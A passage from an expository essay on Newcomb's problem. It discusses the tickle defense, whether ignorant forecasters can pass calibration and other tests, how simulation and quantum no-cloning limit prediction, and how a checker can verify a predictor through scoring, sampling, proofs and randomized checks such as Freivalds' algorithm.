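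Whether the defense works in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what the predictor bases its prediction on. If it uses only your initial inclination, and you notice that you are inclined to take one box, you can infer that the million is there whatever you do next. Ahmed suspected that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment thought the program worked this way, in which case under EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal agrees with the inference but sees little reason to think they believed this. Viger and colleagues, however, imagine a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, reasons that the predictor Cassandra must have been convinced too, and then takes both. They say Cassandra would have foreseen this change of mind, so noticing your first inclination isn't enough to tell you what she predicted.

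Another objection is that the defense gets rid of the problem without solving it. A player whose self-knowledge screens off her act doesn't believe the conditional probabilities that define a Newcomb problem. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that CDT would then be irrelevant, because it and EDT would never use different probabilities. Ahmed similarly says that if you can feel the tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion case. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation. He still thinks that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and count against EDT.

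Neal replies that people also differ in the rule they use to decide. Everyone in a Newcomb problem has the same information about the setup and wants the money, so differences in their choices must come from their decision rules or from how well they apply them. He constructs a matching smoking case in which everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but the lesion makes people more likely to follow a rule such as CDT. People with the lesion don't have a distinctive craving, so Susan doesn't learn that she probably has it until she decides to smoke, and the tickle defense doesn't help her.

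Ahmed and Eells both rejected the possibility that the lesion causes smoking by affecting which decision rule people follow. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so he concluded that the lesion could not work through the choice between the two rules. Neal accepts this for the usual story, but in his version everybody knows about the correlation. Eells argued that the lesion could change a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule. Neal answers that this argument requires everyone involved to have found the correct rule, and decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem show that many careful people have not.

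This seems a good answer for a player who hasn't decided between the rules, since she may discover which one she follows only by choosing. It is weaker for someone who has defended CDT for years. If she knows that she will take both boxes, and that the predictor is usually right about people like her, she expects the opaque box to be empty even before she chooses.

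## Tests that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass

Neal's category predictor relies only on how often people of each kind take one box, so its most honest forecast for a player is a probability, such as an 80 percent chance of taking one box. A single game can't show that this forecast was wrong, because it also allowed a 20 percent chance that the player would take both boxes. A checker has to judge many forecasts together, and someone who knows nothing about the players may be able to pass the test by choosing the forecasts carefully.

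### Calibration

The usual test is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, about 20 percent of the days given a 20 percent chance, and so on. The forecasts are scored by the average gap between each figure and the actual frequency of rain on the days it was given, weighted by how often the forecaster used that figure. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on how poorly calibrated pundits are. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave a probability of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time.

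Calibration penalizes overconfidence but doesn't reward a forecaster for telling one case from another. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100 and 0 percent, and is always right, is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 percent every day.

In Newcomb's problem, if 80 percent of players take one box, a predictor that gives every player an 80 percent chance of one-boxing is calibrated. But if it puts the million in the box whenever its forecast is above 50 percent, it does so for every player, and its record gives a follower of EDT no reason to one-box.

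### Passing without any knowledge

That predictor had to know how common one-boxing is. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. By choosing its forecasts partly at random, a forecaster can be almost certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

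The simplest example is a weaker test, in which the checker compares only the average forecast with the overall share of one-boxers. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that lets a forecaster with no knowledge pass. The forecaster says 100 percent if the average of its past forecasts is too low, 0 percent if it is too high, and 50 percent if it is exactly right.

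| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one-boxing | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Boxes taken | one | one | both | one | both |
| Sum of forecasts minus number of one-boxers | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The bottom row stays within 0.5 of zero whatever the players do, so after 100 games the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share of one-boxers. But the individual forecasts are very inaccurate. The rule gave a forecast of 100 percent three times in the table, and only one of those three players took one box, so the rule would fail a calibration test.

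No fixed forecasting rule can be sure of passing a calibration test, for a reason given in *U-Calibration* (2023). If the players can work out each forecast in advance, they can take both boxes whenever the forecast of one-boxing is at least 50 percent, and one box otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster can prevent this by randomizing, so that the players can't work out the forecast before they choose. Gupta and Ramdas note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) that this protection disappears if the players can see the random draw. Players in Newcomb's problem normally don't see the forecast before they choose, so a forecaster with no knowledge would have the secrecy it needs.

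Gupta and Ramdas also describe a loophole that lets a forecaster become calibrated by a fixed rule, without randomizing. The forecaster quotes a narrow range, such as 79 to 81 percent, and the checker scores the upper figure if the player takes one box and the lower figure if she takes both. A checker should therefore insist on a single number.

### Why randomizing is enough

Hart proves the result by imagining a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides the weather and wants the forecasts to look bad. In Newcomb's problem, the rainmaker would decide what each player chooses. The argument has four steps:

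1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities in it. It could work out the chance of rain each day and announce that chance, rounded to the nearest 10 percent.
2. It would say "70 percent" only when the chance was between 65 and 75 percent. Over many such days, the frequency of rain would probably be within 5 points of the average chance, and so between 60 and 80 percent. The forecast would be off by at most 10 points.
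3. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the calibration error down to about 10 points.
4. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the forecaster must also have a single strategy that does this against every rainmaker. It can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

The last step is valid because the game is finite and both sides may randomize. Without such conditions, having a good reply to each strategy doesn't guarantee that one reply is good against them all. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. In the game of matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin, and you win if the sides match. If you knew that your opponent showed heads 70 percent of the time, you could always show heads and win 70 percent of the time. Against any strategy you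 know, you can win at least half the time. By the theorem, there must be one strategy that wins at least half the time against everybody, and in this game you can do this by tossing your coin.

Hart shows that 1,000 forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 10 percentage points, and a million are enough for one point. His proof doesn't include an explicit procedure for making each day's forecast, but others have since provided some.

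### Any finite test that is fair to experts

A checker could look for patterns that plain calibration misses. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, the outcomes follow a repeating pattern, which in Newcomb's problem would be two two-boxers followed by two one-boxers. Someone who says "50 percent" every time is calibrated, even if the checker scores the odd and even games separately. But a checker who scored only the games that come right after two two-boxers would notice the problem, because those players always take one box. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can nevertheless, in the long run, be calibrated simultaneously on the games selected by every rule that a computer could apply to the past outcomes.

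Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general result, which covers any test that uses the forecasts and the outcomes to give a verdict after a fixed number of games. If anyone who announces the true probabilities will pass the test at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the players do.

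To be fair to true experts, the checker can fail a forecast only if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 5 percent or less. In a single game, a forecaster who says "50 percent" is therefore safe. Over five games, forecasts of 50 percent give each of the 32 possible sequences a probability of 3.1 percent, so the checker could decide to fail them if, say, all five players took one box. A forecaster who knows this can put the chance of one-boxing at 60 percent each time, which gives that sequence a probability of 7.8 percent. The checker might fail those forecasts on a different sequence, such as five two-boxers. But the forecaster can choose at random among several ways of forecasting, and will then probably pass whichever sequence occurs.

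The general proof also uses a minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the process generating the outcomes could announce the true probabilities and pass. An opponent gains nothing by choosing at random among several processes, because the mixture is itself a process whose probabilities the forecaster could announce. Foster and Vohra add that a secret test is no better, since a forecaster can treat it as a random mixture of known tests.

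### Ways out, and what they cost

Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can still pass even if the checker can collect as much data as she likes before failing it, provided that she sees only the forecasts it actually makes. Shmaya extended the result to practically any test of this kind that a mathematician could define, including tests that can't be decided without an infinite record.

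The checker can do better if the forecaster has to hand over a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for situations that may never arise. For example, it might have to say how likely the seventh player would be to take one box if the first six all did. A test that Dekel and Feinberg published in 2006 assigns each theory a set of infinite sequences of outcomes. If the theory is true, the actual sequence is certain to be in its set, but the set is so small, in a topological sense, that few other theories give the sequence any chance of being in it. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) refines the test so that an ignorant forecaster, however it randomizes, is certain to fail on some sequences.

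Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that doesn't need it in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). A checker can fail a forecaster after finitely many games in some versions, but can never conclusively pass one, and Foster and Vohra point out that an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time to fail. Such a test would be little help to someone who has watched 100 games.

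A checker can also restrict the theories that a forecaster may propose. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) found a test that works from one forecast to the next and that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. It requires the process to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. A true expert whose theory isn't exchangeable may fail. This is a serious drawback in Newcomb's problem, where a skilled predictor may repeatedly give one player a 95 percent chance of one-boxing and the next a 10 percent chance. Tight restrictions also make the expert less useful. If the checker already knew that every player had the same independent chance of one-boxing, she could estimate that chance herself by counting.

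Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) that can tell, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, if one of them does. One way to compare forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities each gave to what happened. Suppose Omega gives each of 50 players an 80 percent chance of taking one box and each of another 50 a 20 percent chance, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second take one box. A rival gives everyone a 50 percent chance. Omega's product is more than 200 million times the rival's. If the rival's forecasts had been the true probabilities, Omega would have had less than one chance in 200 million of getting so far ahead.

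This comparison shows that Omega knows something the rival doesn't, but not that Omega's probabilities are correct. If neither forecaster knows the truth, both may be able to pass the comparison with false forecasts.

Someone who wants good advice may not need to know whether the adviser is a true expert. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski describe contracts under which the client dismisses the adviser if, after a grace period, the client's average payoff falls below what it would have been without advice. A sufficiently patient client gets nearly the full benefit of a true expert's advice, and does almost as well with an ignorant adviser as with none. Such a contract would suit someone who bets on the choices of thousands of players, but not a player who faces the boxes once.

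### When faking takes too much computation

Sandroni's theorem guarantees that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing, but the forecaster may not be able to carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that takes the checker very little computation, but that an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if it could solve very hard computational problems.

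A working-paper version, also called *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006), gives one example that uses prime factors. If 1 stands for a one-boxer and 0 for a two-boxer, a series of choices can spell out numbers in binary. The forecaster automatically passes on most series. But when a series spells a number followed by its prime factors, such as 91, 13, 7, the forecaster fails if, after seeing the number, it gave the correct factors a probability below, say, 5 percent.

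A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because outcomes that really have less than a 5 percent chance rarely happen. But to pass, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors at least a 5 percent chance for every number, including numbers hundreds of digits long. Anyone could then factor a huge number by drawing a few dozen guesses from its forecasts and multiplying to see which was right. No one knows how to factor such numbers efficiently, and much of modern cryptography depends on that. The working paper also has a test that is even harder to pass without knowledge, and shows that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a test that the forecaster can't pass without knowledge and that needs only moderately more time than that limit.

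Sandroni's result seems relevant to Newcomb's problem, although Fortnow and Vohra conclude that it has little relevance to practical forecasting. Their test can expose a fraud only if the outcomes happen to encode the answers to hard computational problems, and people's choices between boxes won't do that. An ignorant forecaster can pass an ordinary calibration test without solving such problems. Omega is also supposed to be a superintelligence, so a checker shouldn't rely on it lacking computing power.

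### Why flat predictions are harder to fake

Omega fills the box or leaves it empty, so in the standard problem it has to say "one box" or "both". It can't protect itself by saying "50 percent". A guesser who tosses a coin for each prediction gets through n games without an error with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the players choose. If the players' choices are independent and evenly split, no other way of guessing does better. (When most players make the same choice, always predicting it does do better. If 95 percent take one box, someone who always says "one box" has a 60 percent chance of surviving ten games, but only a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 100.)

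This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, because a test that fails a predictor at its first mistake is very likely to fail some true experts. Suppose an expert knows that each of 100 players has an 80 percent chance of taking one box. If it must predict a single choice for each player, its best policy is to say "one box" every time, and its chance of being right about all 100 is about one in five billion. The test would almost certainly fail this expert, even though it knows everything there is to know about the players. That is acceptable for a checker, because the claim about Omega is that it almost always foresees the choice, which this expert can't do.

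The theorems are a more serious problem for a claim about an individual, such as "this player is 80 percent likely to one-box". In the example with two groups of 50, Omega's figures match the frequencies perfectly, but the record would look the same if 40 players in the first group had been certain to take one box and the other ten certain to take both. In that case, a player who knew which kind she was could ignore the 80 percent.

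A checker can still test whether Omega has any skill by counting every forecast above 50 percent as a prediction of "one box" and every forecast below it as a prediction of "both". Scored this way, Omega correctly predicted the choices of 80 of the 100 players, including 80 percent of those who took one box and 80 percent of those who took both. Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. This test also fails some honest forecasters, such as one who says "50 percent" about everybody because the players are unpredictable. A follower of EDT loses nothing by rejecting that forecaster, whose predictions would give her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

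## What the method of prediction adds to the record

To show by counting alone that a predictor is right 9,999 times in 10,000, a checker needs about 60,000 games without a mistake. If she knows how the predictor works, she may need far fewer.

In the clearest case, Neal imagines a player that is an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. It deliberates in artificial surroundings, with no input from outside. The predictor copies the player's complete state, runs the copy in the same surroundings on a faster computer, and sees what it chooses before the original has decided. The two start in the same state and receive the same inputs, so they make the same choice. A checker who understands this has good reason to trust even the first prediction, when the predictor has no record.

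The method could still fail in practice. The player might draw random numbers from a device that the predictor didn't copy, or a careless assistant might put the money in the wrong boxes. A short record will probably reveal such faults if they are common. Suppose the checker gives a 50 percent chance that the copying works perfectly, and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 1. After 100 successes and no failures, the probability that it works perfectly is about 99 percent. Someone who started with a 1 percent chance of perfection, and spread the rest the same way, would reach only about 50 percent. But if the checker mainly fears rare faults, and spreads her other 50 percent evenly between 0.99 and 1, the same record raises the probability of perfection only from 50 to 61 percent, and she would learn more by looking for the faults directly.

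### What a long record says about the method

A record can also be evidence of how the predictor works. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on free choice in quantum theory, describes a predictor that has been right in all thousand games played so far, with some players taking one box and some taking both. If the players split evenly, counting successes alone can't rule out an error rate of about 0.6 percent for each choice. But suppose you have ruled out cheating, and the only two methods you can think of are sorting people into categories, with an accuracy of 0.8, and some unknown method with an accuracy of 0.9999. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the unknown method by about 1.25. Even if you initially thought that method a trillion times less likely, 124 successes would make the two about equally probable.

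Neal allows a player to reason this way, and to infer that the predictor simulates thoughts because nothing else could explain its accuracy. This inference depends on ruling out the alternatives. A category predictor could be right 99 percent of the time if people in the same category nearly always chose alike. It would be about 21,000 times less likely than the 0.9999 method to get through a thousand games without an error, but that isn't enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one against the 0.9999 method. Inferring the method from the record also requires an argument about which methods could be so accurate.

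### Why a stray memory matters

Neal argues that his category predictor can improve by using more attributes, perhaps including details of brain anatomy down to the strengths of individual synapses. But no two people are alike in that much detail, so the predictor can't look up how similar people chose. Using those details would require knowing how a brain works and calculating what the player's brain will do. Even then, some people's choices may depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether their pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal concludes that accuracy of about 0.9999 requires a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts and of the room.

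The predictor would have to run the simulation faster than real life to fill the boxes in time. If no computer were fast enough, the predictor could in theory slow the player by placing her in a strong gravitational field, which Neal admits is utterly impractical. It would also have to isolate the deliberation room, since a noise from the street might start a new train of thought.

The more choices accidents decide, the more they limit the predictor's accuracy. Suppose they decide the choice of one player in 1,000, and the predictor can do no better than toss a coin for those players. It will be wrong about one player in 2,000, for an accuracy of 0.9995. To reach 0.9999 without foreseeing the accidents, it needs a population in which accidents decide at most one choice in 5,000.

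The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2006). He argues that anything that can reliably predict your choice could predict everything else about you, since you could base the choice on any memory you like, and he counts such a thing as another copy of you. In the post, a player tests the predictor by recalling a summer camp counselor who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. Aaronson calls the problem of predicting the choice "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would solve every other problem in their class.

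A commenter on the post objected that the predictor needs to know only which box you will take, and that a small part of your brain might be enough to predict that. Aaronson answered that the choice could depend on any part. Another commenter doubted this, since people have limited powers of thought and can't really base a decision on just anything. The first commenter added that if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor could check whether a player knew it and accepted it.

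These objections seem right about the accuracy a record measures. Aaronson's argument shows what a predictor would need to predict you correctly however you used your memories. But a record depends on what players actually do, and most may never decide by counting the letters in "candy bar".

### Foreseeing the result without following the steps

You can sometimes know how a process will end without going through it, because many different paths lead to the same result. A computer program might do a million steps of arithmetic and then return 42, whatever the arithmetic gave. Anyone who reads the last line can predict the output. Likewise, you can be almost certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without foreseeing a single move.

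Some deliberate choices can be predicted without simulating the person's thinking. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing for years may reason differently each time she considers the problem, but she will nearly always decide to take both boxes. An undecided player is harder to predict, because one more thought could change her choice. A predictor could therefore be very accurate without simulating anyone if it accepted only people with settled opinions. Neal's conditions don't allow it to exclude everyone who is inclined to think carefully, but they allow a good deal of selection.

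Such a record would be less useful to a follower of evidential decision theory than it looks. People who know their own opinions, and know that the predictor bases its prediction on them, can work out what is in the box before they choose, as the philosophy student in Cassandra's game show can. The players whose choice still gives them evidence about the contents tend to be undecided, and they are also the hardest to predict by a shortcut.

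Experiments on predicting choices haven't come close to 0.9999. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) discusses a study in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons people would press. They were right about 60 percent of the time. Years earlier, Aaronson had written a program that asked people to type G and H in any order and guessed each letter from crude patterns in the previous ones. It was regularly right about 70 percent of the time without a scan. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Soon and colleagues took steps to prevent one press from influencing the next, and Aaronson would like to see both methods tried on the same presses. Both figures are above the break-even accuracy of 0.5005, but the people in these experiments had no reason to think hard about which button to press.

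### Whether anyone could copy a person closely enough

If predicting a person requires simulation, the main obstacle may be getting the necessary information about that person. Aaronson argues that the predictor needs only a little more computing power than the player has. In a world that obeyed classical physics, it could also measure the position and velocity of every molecule to any precision without disturbing the player, and calculate what would happen next.

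Quantum physics rules that out. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof is short. The state of a quantum bit can be written as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

where α and β determine the chances of finding 0 or 1 when you measure it. Two copies would together be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

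Quantum processes are linear, so they can multiply α and β by fixed numbers and add the results, but they can't square them or multiply them together. Measuring the bit first doesn't help, because measurement reveals only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

Digital computers are also made of quantum parts, but they store information in a coarse form that engineers can read and copy without disturbing it. Scientists don't know whether a person's choices depend only on similarly coarse features of the brain. Aaronson describes how they might also depend on finer details. A single photon could slightly alter the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that control whether a nerve cell fires. The cell might then fire when it otherwise wouldn't have, and set off others. Neuroscientists model the opening of these channels as random, but according to Christof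 Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, nobody knows how much of the randomness comes from quantum effects.

If chance events in the brain settle some choices, even a predictor that knew everything it could about a player would know only the probability of each choice. Aaronson suggests in a blog post that if you have a probability p of taking one box, the predictor should put the million in the box with the same probability. Your expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), so you still do best to make p equal to 1. But as Neal points out, the predictor's accuracy falls as low as one-half when p is one-half.

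Neal guesses, though he calls the guess only somewhat informed, that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the player, but that for some players this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. If he is right, simulation may not reach 0.9999 accuracy for every player either, and a checker who hears that figure quoted for human players should be more suspicious of it than if she knew no physics.

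Knowing the method can also change how people play. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of each player and goes by the majority. The player and the simulations all take one box with probability p, each using independent randomness. The real player does slightly better with p at about 0.99983 than with p = 1, which guarantees $1,000,000. She then takes both boxes about one time in 6,000, and two of the three simulations hardly ever do the same. The gain averages only eight cents, but the predictor is now wrong about one time in 6,000, which puts its accuracy below 0.9999 even if the simulations reproduce her thinking perfectly.

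### What Omega has to know that you don't

A predictor doesn't have to simulate you for your choice to be evidence about its prediction. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) works out how much more the predictor has to know than you do. His Omega uses its data to calculate a probability ω that you will take one box, then tosses a biased coin that puts the million in the box with probability ω. You don't know ω. Let p be your own probability that you will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of ω given what you know, which measures how widely you think Omega's forecast might differ from yours.

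Hoang makes several assumptions. You aren't certain what you will choose, so p is neither 0 nor 1. You believe that Omega reasons by Bayes' rule, started from the same prior as you, and has all your data and perhaps more. Under these assumptions, the expected payoff given one-boxing is at least as high as the payoff given two-boxing if and only if

K/M ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p)),

where K is the sure prize and M the large one, as before.

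The proof depends on what Hoang calls the argument of authority. Since Omega knows everything you know and reasons as you do, you would adopt its probability if it told you what it was. For a given ω, then, the chance that you take one box is ω, and because of the coin, so is the chance that the million is there. The coin is independent of your choice, so the chance of both is ω². Averaged over the values ω might have, that is p² + σ². Dividing by p, the probability of one-boxing, gives the chance of finding the million if you take one box:

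p + σ²/p.

A similar calculation gives p − σ²/(1 − p) if you take both boxes. The difference between these two values is σ²/(p(1 − p)), and one-boxing is better when M times this difference is greater than K. This is Lewis's break-even formula again, since the difference equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1.

Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and that Omega's forecast is equally likely to be either of two figures:

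| Omega's possible forecasts of one-boxing | Chance of the million if you take one box | Chance of the million if you take both | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | both boxes |
| 49% or 51% | 50.02% | 49.98% | both boxes |
| 48% or 52% | 50.08% | 49.92% | one box |
| 10% or 90% | 82% | 18% | one box |
| 1% or 99% | 98.02% | 1.98% | one box |

For EDT to recommend one-boxing with the usual prizes, Omega needs to know only slightly more about you than you do. If it has exactly your data, σ² is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes, however large the large prize is. Giving Omega extra data never reduces σ². If you are sure that Omega will be nearly certain of your choice, whichever it is, σ²/(p(1 − p)) is close to 1 and EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the large prize is clearly bigger than the sure one.

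"Nearly certain" has to be judged against how well you can already predict yourself. Suppose the philosopher who defends two-boxing gives herself a 0.1 percent chance of taking one box. A predictor that is always at least 99 percent certain might predict two-boxing every time, which would add nothing to what she already knows. For her choice to be good evidence of what was predicted, the predictor would have to identify the rare occasions when she takes one box.

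Hoang's theorem is about the player's beliefs, so she can't use it to check that Omega has the extra data, but she can use it to decide what to look for. An examination that measures things she can't observe in herself could give Omega such data, while a questionnaire about her opinions probably couldn't. If she had all of Omega's data, she would know ω, and EDT would recommend both boxes as long as the coin was independent of her choice. Hoang leaves open the most realistic case, in which each of them knows things the other doesn't, though he expects one-boxing to look better the more Omega knows relative to her.

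### If you might be the simulation

Learning that the predictor works by simulation can give you reason to think it is very accurate. But if a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and have the same kinds of thoughts, as Neal assumes, you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulated one. Aaronson adds that pinching yourself won't help, since the simulated player would do the same and feel the same.

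This changes the advice of causal decision theory. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one-half, so one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

whatever the predictor's accuracy. A chance of more than one in 1,001 that you are the simulation would be enough. EDT also recommends one box, so the two theories no longer disagree. The calculation assumes that a simulated player cares what happens to the real one. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to, because she can never be sure that she isn't the real one herself. Someone who thinks simulations aren't conscious can be sure she is real, and for her CDT still recommends both boxes.

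The simulation also casts doubt on what the player has been told. For the simulated player to think as the real one will, she must be told the same things, including that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. This is false when the simulated player hears it, because the predictor has not filled the boxes yet. An honest predictor could avoid lying by telling both players that it has either filled the boxes or is now finding out how to fill them. But then the player can no longer be confident that her choice comes too late to affect what is in the boxes, which is one of the usual conditions of Newcomb's problem.

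The record of past games is less of a problem, provided a real game is going on. A simulated player who saw a different record might choose differently, so the predictor has a reason to show the simulated player the same record the real player will see. The simulated player then sees a true record if the real one is true.

A more serious possibility, which Neal mentions in a footnote and sets aside, is that there is no real player and no money. The predictor could then invent any record it liked. A longer record, sealed forecasts or witnesses wouldn't make this less likely, because the predictor could simulate them too. This matters if you want to know how accurate the predictor is, but it doesn't affect which choice is better, because both pay nothing if there is no money.

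A commenter on Aaronson's post raised a related doubt. In a simulated world, the predictor could wait for your choice before deciding what your boxes contain, so a simpler explanation of its success is that nobody can fix the contents in advance. Aaronson replied that you are trying to earn money for the real player, whose boxes obey ordinary physics, and that the simulated boxes have to behave the same way.

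A player can limit these doubts by investigating before the examination. If the simulation starts from measurements made in the examination room, the simulated player's earlier memories come from a real person's life. If that person spent a month inspecting the register and interviewing past players, both she and her simulation remember a real investigation. Anything she checks after the examination could be part of the simulation. She can't be certain when the simulation began, since a predictor with enough data might have started it a month earlier. But a predictor that needs the examination to get its data couldn't have started before it.

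## Whether the checker needs the predictor's abilities

A predictor might have to simulate a person's thoughts to be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Whether a checker needs a comparable ability depends on which of four tasks she wants to do:

1. Score past predictions: was the predictor right about the people who have already played?
2. Estimate its accuracy: how often is it right about players of a certain kind?
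3. Confirm one prediction before the outcome: will Ann take one box, as the predictor expects?
4. Prove the method right in every possible case: could it ever be wrong about anyone?

### Scoring and sampling

Someone who knows no meteorology can score a weather forecaster by recording whether it rained each day. A checker can score a Newcomb predictor just as simply, by comparing each prediction with the boxes the player took. The checker doesn't need to know how the predictor made its predictions.

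The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* describes a similar test of a skill the checker may lack. Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one drink into each of two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla tastes both and says which is which, and they do this 50 times. A guesser has less than one chance in a quadrillion of being right every time. Arthur can judge her answers because he poured the drinks, even if they taste the same to him. A checker of Newcomb predictions learns the right answers by waiting until the players choose.

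Estimating accuracy also requires a fair sample, but harder predictions don't require a larger one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of examples needed to learn a prediction rule with the number needed to check a rule that someone else has found. Suppose that some rule in a known family is always right. The number of examples needed to learn a good rule grows with d, a measure of how varied the family is. Checking that a proposed rule has an error rate below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, whatever d is. So a checker needs no more games to test a rule that uses a million facts about each player than to test a rule that uses one.

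Showing an accuracy of 0.9999 still takes tens of thousands of games, but that requires patience and willing players, not a powerful mind.

### Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

A good record doesn't tell you whether the next prediction is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for machine learning by asking how anyone can trust a trained model on one particular input. As the title suggests, one solution is for the model to supply a proof with its answer.

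For example, suppose a program outputs 53 as the largest whole number that divides both 212 and 159. You can check by division that 53 divides both. If the program also gives the equation 212 − 159 = 53, you can see that no larger number will do, because any number that divides both must divide their difference. You have then confirmed the answer without searching for it. Fortnow and Vohra's test for ignorant forecasters similarly relied on the fact that multiplying factors is much easier than finding them.

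In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers questions only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can examine without trusting the genie. You might ask it where to find the wreck of Malaysia Flight 370. One reader of the post asked how anybody would know that ancient remains came from the Ark of the Covenant. Another asked what evidence the genie could show you, before a lottery draw, that certain numbers were going to win. The person who had proposed the lottery question replied that you could buy the tickets and wait. That would confirm the prediction only after the draw, and a forecast of Ann's choice may likewise be impossible to confirm until she has chosen.

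### Checking with random questions

Even when an answer comes without supporting evidence, a few random tests may be enough to check it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published an example for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Someone claims that AB is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

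To test the claim, toss a coin for each entry of a column r, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C multiplied by r. (To multiply a matrix by a column, multiply each row by the column, entry by entry, and add.) If C is the true product, the two results always match. There are four possible columns:

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Do they match? |
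|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | yes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | no |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | no |

The false claim has a 50 percent chance of passing one test, and no false claim about matrices of any size has a better chance. If C has a wrong number in some column, take any r and change only the entry that multiplies that column. This changes the difference between the two results, so they can't match both before and after the change. At least one of every such pair of r's therefore exposes the error. After k independent tests, a false claim has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing them all, which is less than one in a million for 20 tests.

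With matrices this small, you might as well do the multiplication yourself. But for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 tests take at most 60 million.

### Questioning someone much more powerful

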